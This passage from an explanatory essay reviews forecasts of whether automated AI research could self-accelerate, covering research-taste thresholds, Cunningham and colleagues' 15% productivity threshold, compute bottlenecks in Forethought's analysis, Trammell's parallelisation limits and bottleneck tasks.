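The same reader questioned whether the scale holds beyond the human range. Under the model's rule, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The developer answered that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, which flattens the curve. In a survey of 12 people, the gain per standard deviation was also about the same near the top of the human range as across its upper half. The developer advised treating the survey with great caution because it was so small, and it can't show what happens far above the best humans.

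Another reader argued that taste comes from experience with experiments, not from general ability. If so, experiment compute limits taste as well as throughput, and AI systems on fixed hardware would improve more slowly than in the model. Measurements of taste so far don't settle this.

These disputes matter because the median case is close to the threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one developer raised the top researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, after seeing unpublished results from a new evaluation of research taste. These changes would raise the December value of m from 0.248 to about 0.29, and each doubling of taste would take 7% longer than the last instead of 20% longer. Kokotajlo puts the rate at 3, which would raise m to about 0.38, and each doubling would then take less time than the last. The developers disagree on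 whether taste alone could drive an explosion, even though they agree on the structure of the search.

### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling taste or coding. They ask how much research effort increases when AI becomes one unit more capable, whatever the reason. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1.

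The last two factors use proportional changes. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the last factor 6.5. They set the returns to 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

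The actual productivity gain per point is estimated by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain, which works out to a compounded 9% per point. At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, so the next doubling takes longer than the last.

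The fourfold gain is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give only 4.4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the figure to rise as models improve, so a later model could cross the threshold even if none has so far.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough for acceleration. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. The finding that AI research has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends mostly on which measurement of past efficiency gains is right. If the true productivity gain is only twofold, however, the finding would hold for any efficiency figure in this range.

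### Better methods that need more compute

The calibration assumes that capability depends on efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, so a better method is worth the same at every scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. If the lab has already discovered methods with an A of 1,000 and then doubles its compute, capability rises to 40,000. In this model, many automated researchers working on fixed hardware would soon stop increasing capability, even if they kept finding better methods. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale gives this view some support, though real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off.

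Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past progress may exaggerate the problem. Labs expected ever more compute, so they looked for methods that would benefit from it. A lab with fixed compute would have no reason to look for those methods and couldn't test them. Its researchers might instead find methods that get more out of small training runs, as many academic researchers do now. A forecaster who accepts this reply must still assume that many of these small-run methods exist, and past searches provide little evidence about them because few well-funded labs have looked.

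### Whether experiment compute limits the search

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula to set out the objection that automated researchers will run out of compute for experiments. With equal weights for labour L and experiment compute C, research effort is

(½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

As ρ becomes more negative, extra labour can do less to make up for a lack of compute. The table shows how much faster research becomes as labour increases while compute stays fixed.

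| Increase in labour | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 million-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 4 |

For a ρ of −0.2, Forethought rounds the ceiling on research speedup to 30-fold, even with unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers. With any such ceiling, progress eventually slows, because improvements keep getting harder to find while effort can no longer grow. A 30-fold speedup would still, for a while, compress a year of progress into 12 days.

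This dispute is hard to settle with data because, as the first row shows, a tenfold increase in labour has nearly the same effect in all three columns, although the ceilings differ enormously. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well labour substitutes for compute, but their results were inconclusive. The AI Futures Model reflects the same uncertainty, with a 90% interval of 2-fold to 201-fold for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

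Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need in the past. Whether this helps depends on how large a lab's tests have to be. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 trials a month and its methods become ten times as efficient. It can now run 1,000 if each trial only has to reach a fixed level of performance, but still only 100 if each trial has to use a fixed share of the compute for the final training run. Each assumption holds for some discoveries. The Chinchilla rule, for example, needed large tests. The AI Futures Model's developers add that labs with abundant labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

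Some forecasts assume the stricter view. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experiment compute constant while cognitive labour grows with software quality.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

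### Whether parallel searchers duplicate each other

With more compute, a lab could run more searchers, but they might make the same discoveries. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing, unlike a second copy of a factory, which doubles output. The forecasters' law allows for some duplication through λ, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

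Estimating λ from a small group of agents can greatly overstate what a much larger group can do. Suppose 1,000 promising variants are within reach, and each agent picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. A hundred agents will test about 95 different variants, a thousand will test about 632, and ten thousand will test practically all 1,000. λ therefore falls from close to 1 to close to 0 as the number of agents grows.

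Agents could avoid duplicates by sharing a list of what they have tried, but when each trial builds on the last, they still have to wait for results. If each trial takes three days, a lab can complete only about 120 such steps a year, however many agents it runs. Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelisation technology, which covers everything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as better coordination or faster chips. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to use it in parallel.

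This gives three possible outcomes when the ordinary model predicts an explosion. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the explosion happens as predicted. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the methods themselves, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Past data can't show which case applies, because there have seldom been enough human researchers for limits on parallel work to matter.

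Trammell accepts that AI agents are easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and logs instantly, which could bring a large one-time gain. But identical agents also tend to have the same ideas, as the experiments with automated search showed. Better taste would avoid this problem because it raises the value of each trial without adding searchers. The fastest scenarios in the AI Futures Model depend on such improvements in taste.

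Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a related test by METR, in which agents working on the speedrun found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The apple-picking model predicts the same plateau, so the test can't show whether the cause is duplicated work or a shortage of improvements that agents are able to find.

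### Whether bottleneck tasks cap the gain

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the recipe model) describes a different limit. If AI can do only some research tasks, adding more AI helps less and less, because people still have to do the rest. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Research as a whole would then be about 9 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could make it only 10 times faster.

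This argument assumes that every trial must go through the same fixed steps. A lab might instead favour variants that skip the slow step. For example, if human judgement of results is the bottleneck, the lab could concentrate on improvements that a program can score. Weitzman's recombination model has a similar limit, but investment can raise it.

Forecasters who expect an explosion reply that the limit disappears once AI can do every task. For coding, the AI Futures Model assumes that tasks barely substitute for one another but that AI can eventually do all of them. Until then, a few tasks that AI can't do can slow the whole lab, so when the last task is automated matters more than the average level of automation.

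Cunningham and colleagues show that bottlenecks can also lie in the methods themselves. Suppose training requires two processes, each taking half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that process alone can make training more than twice as efficient. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures.
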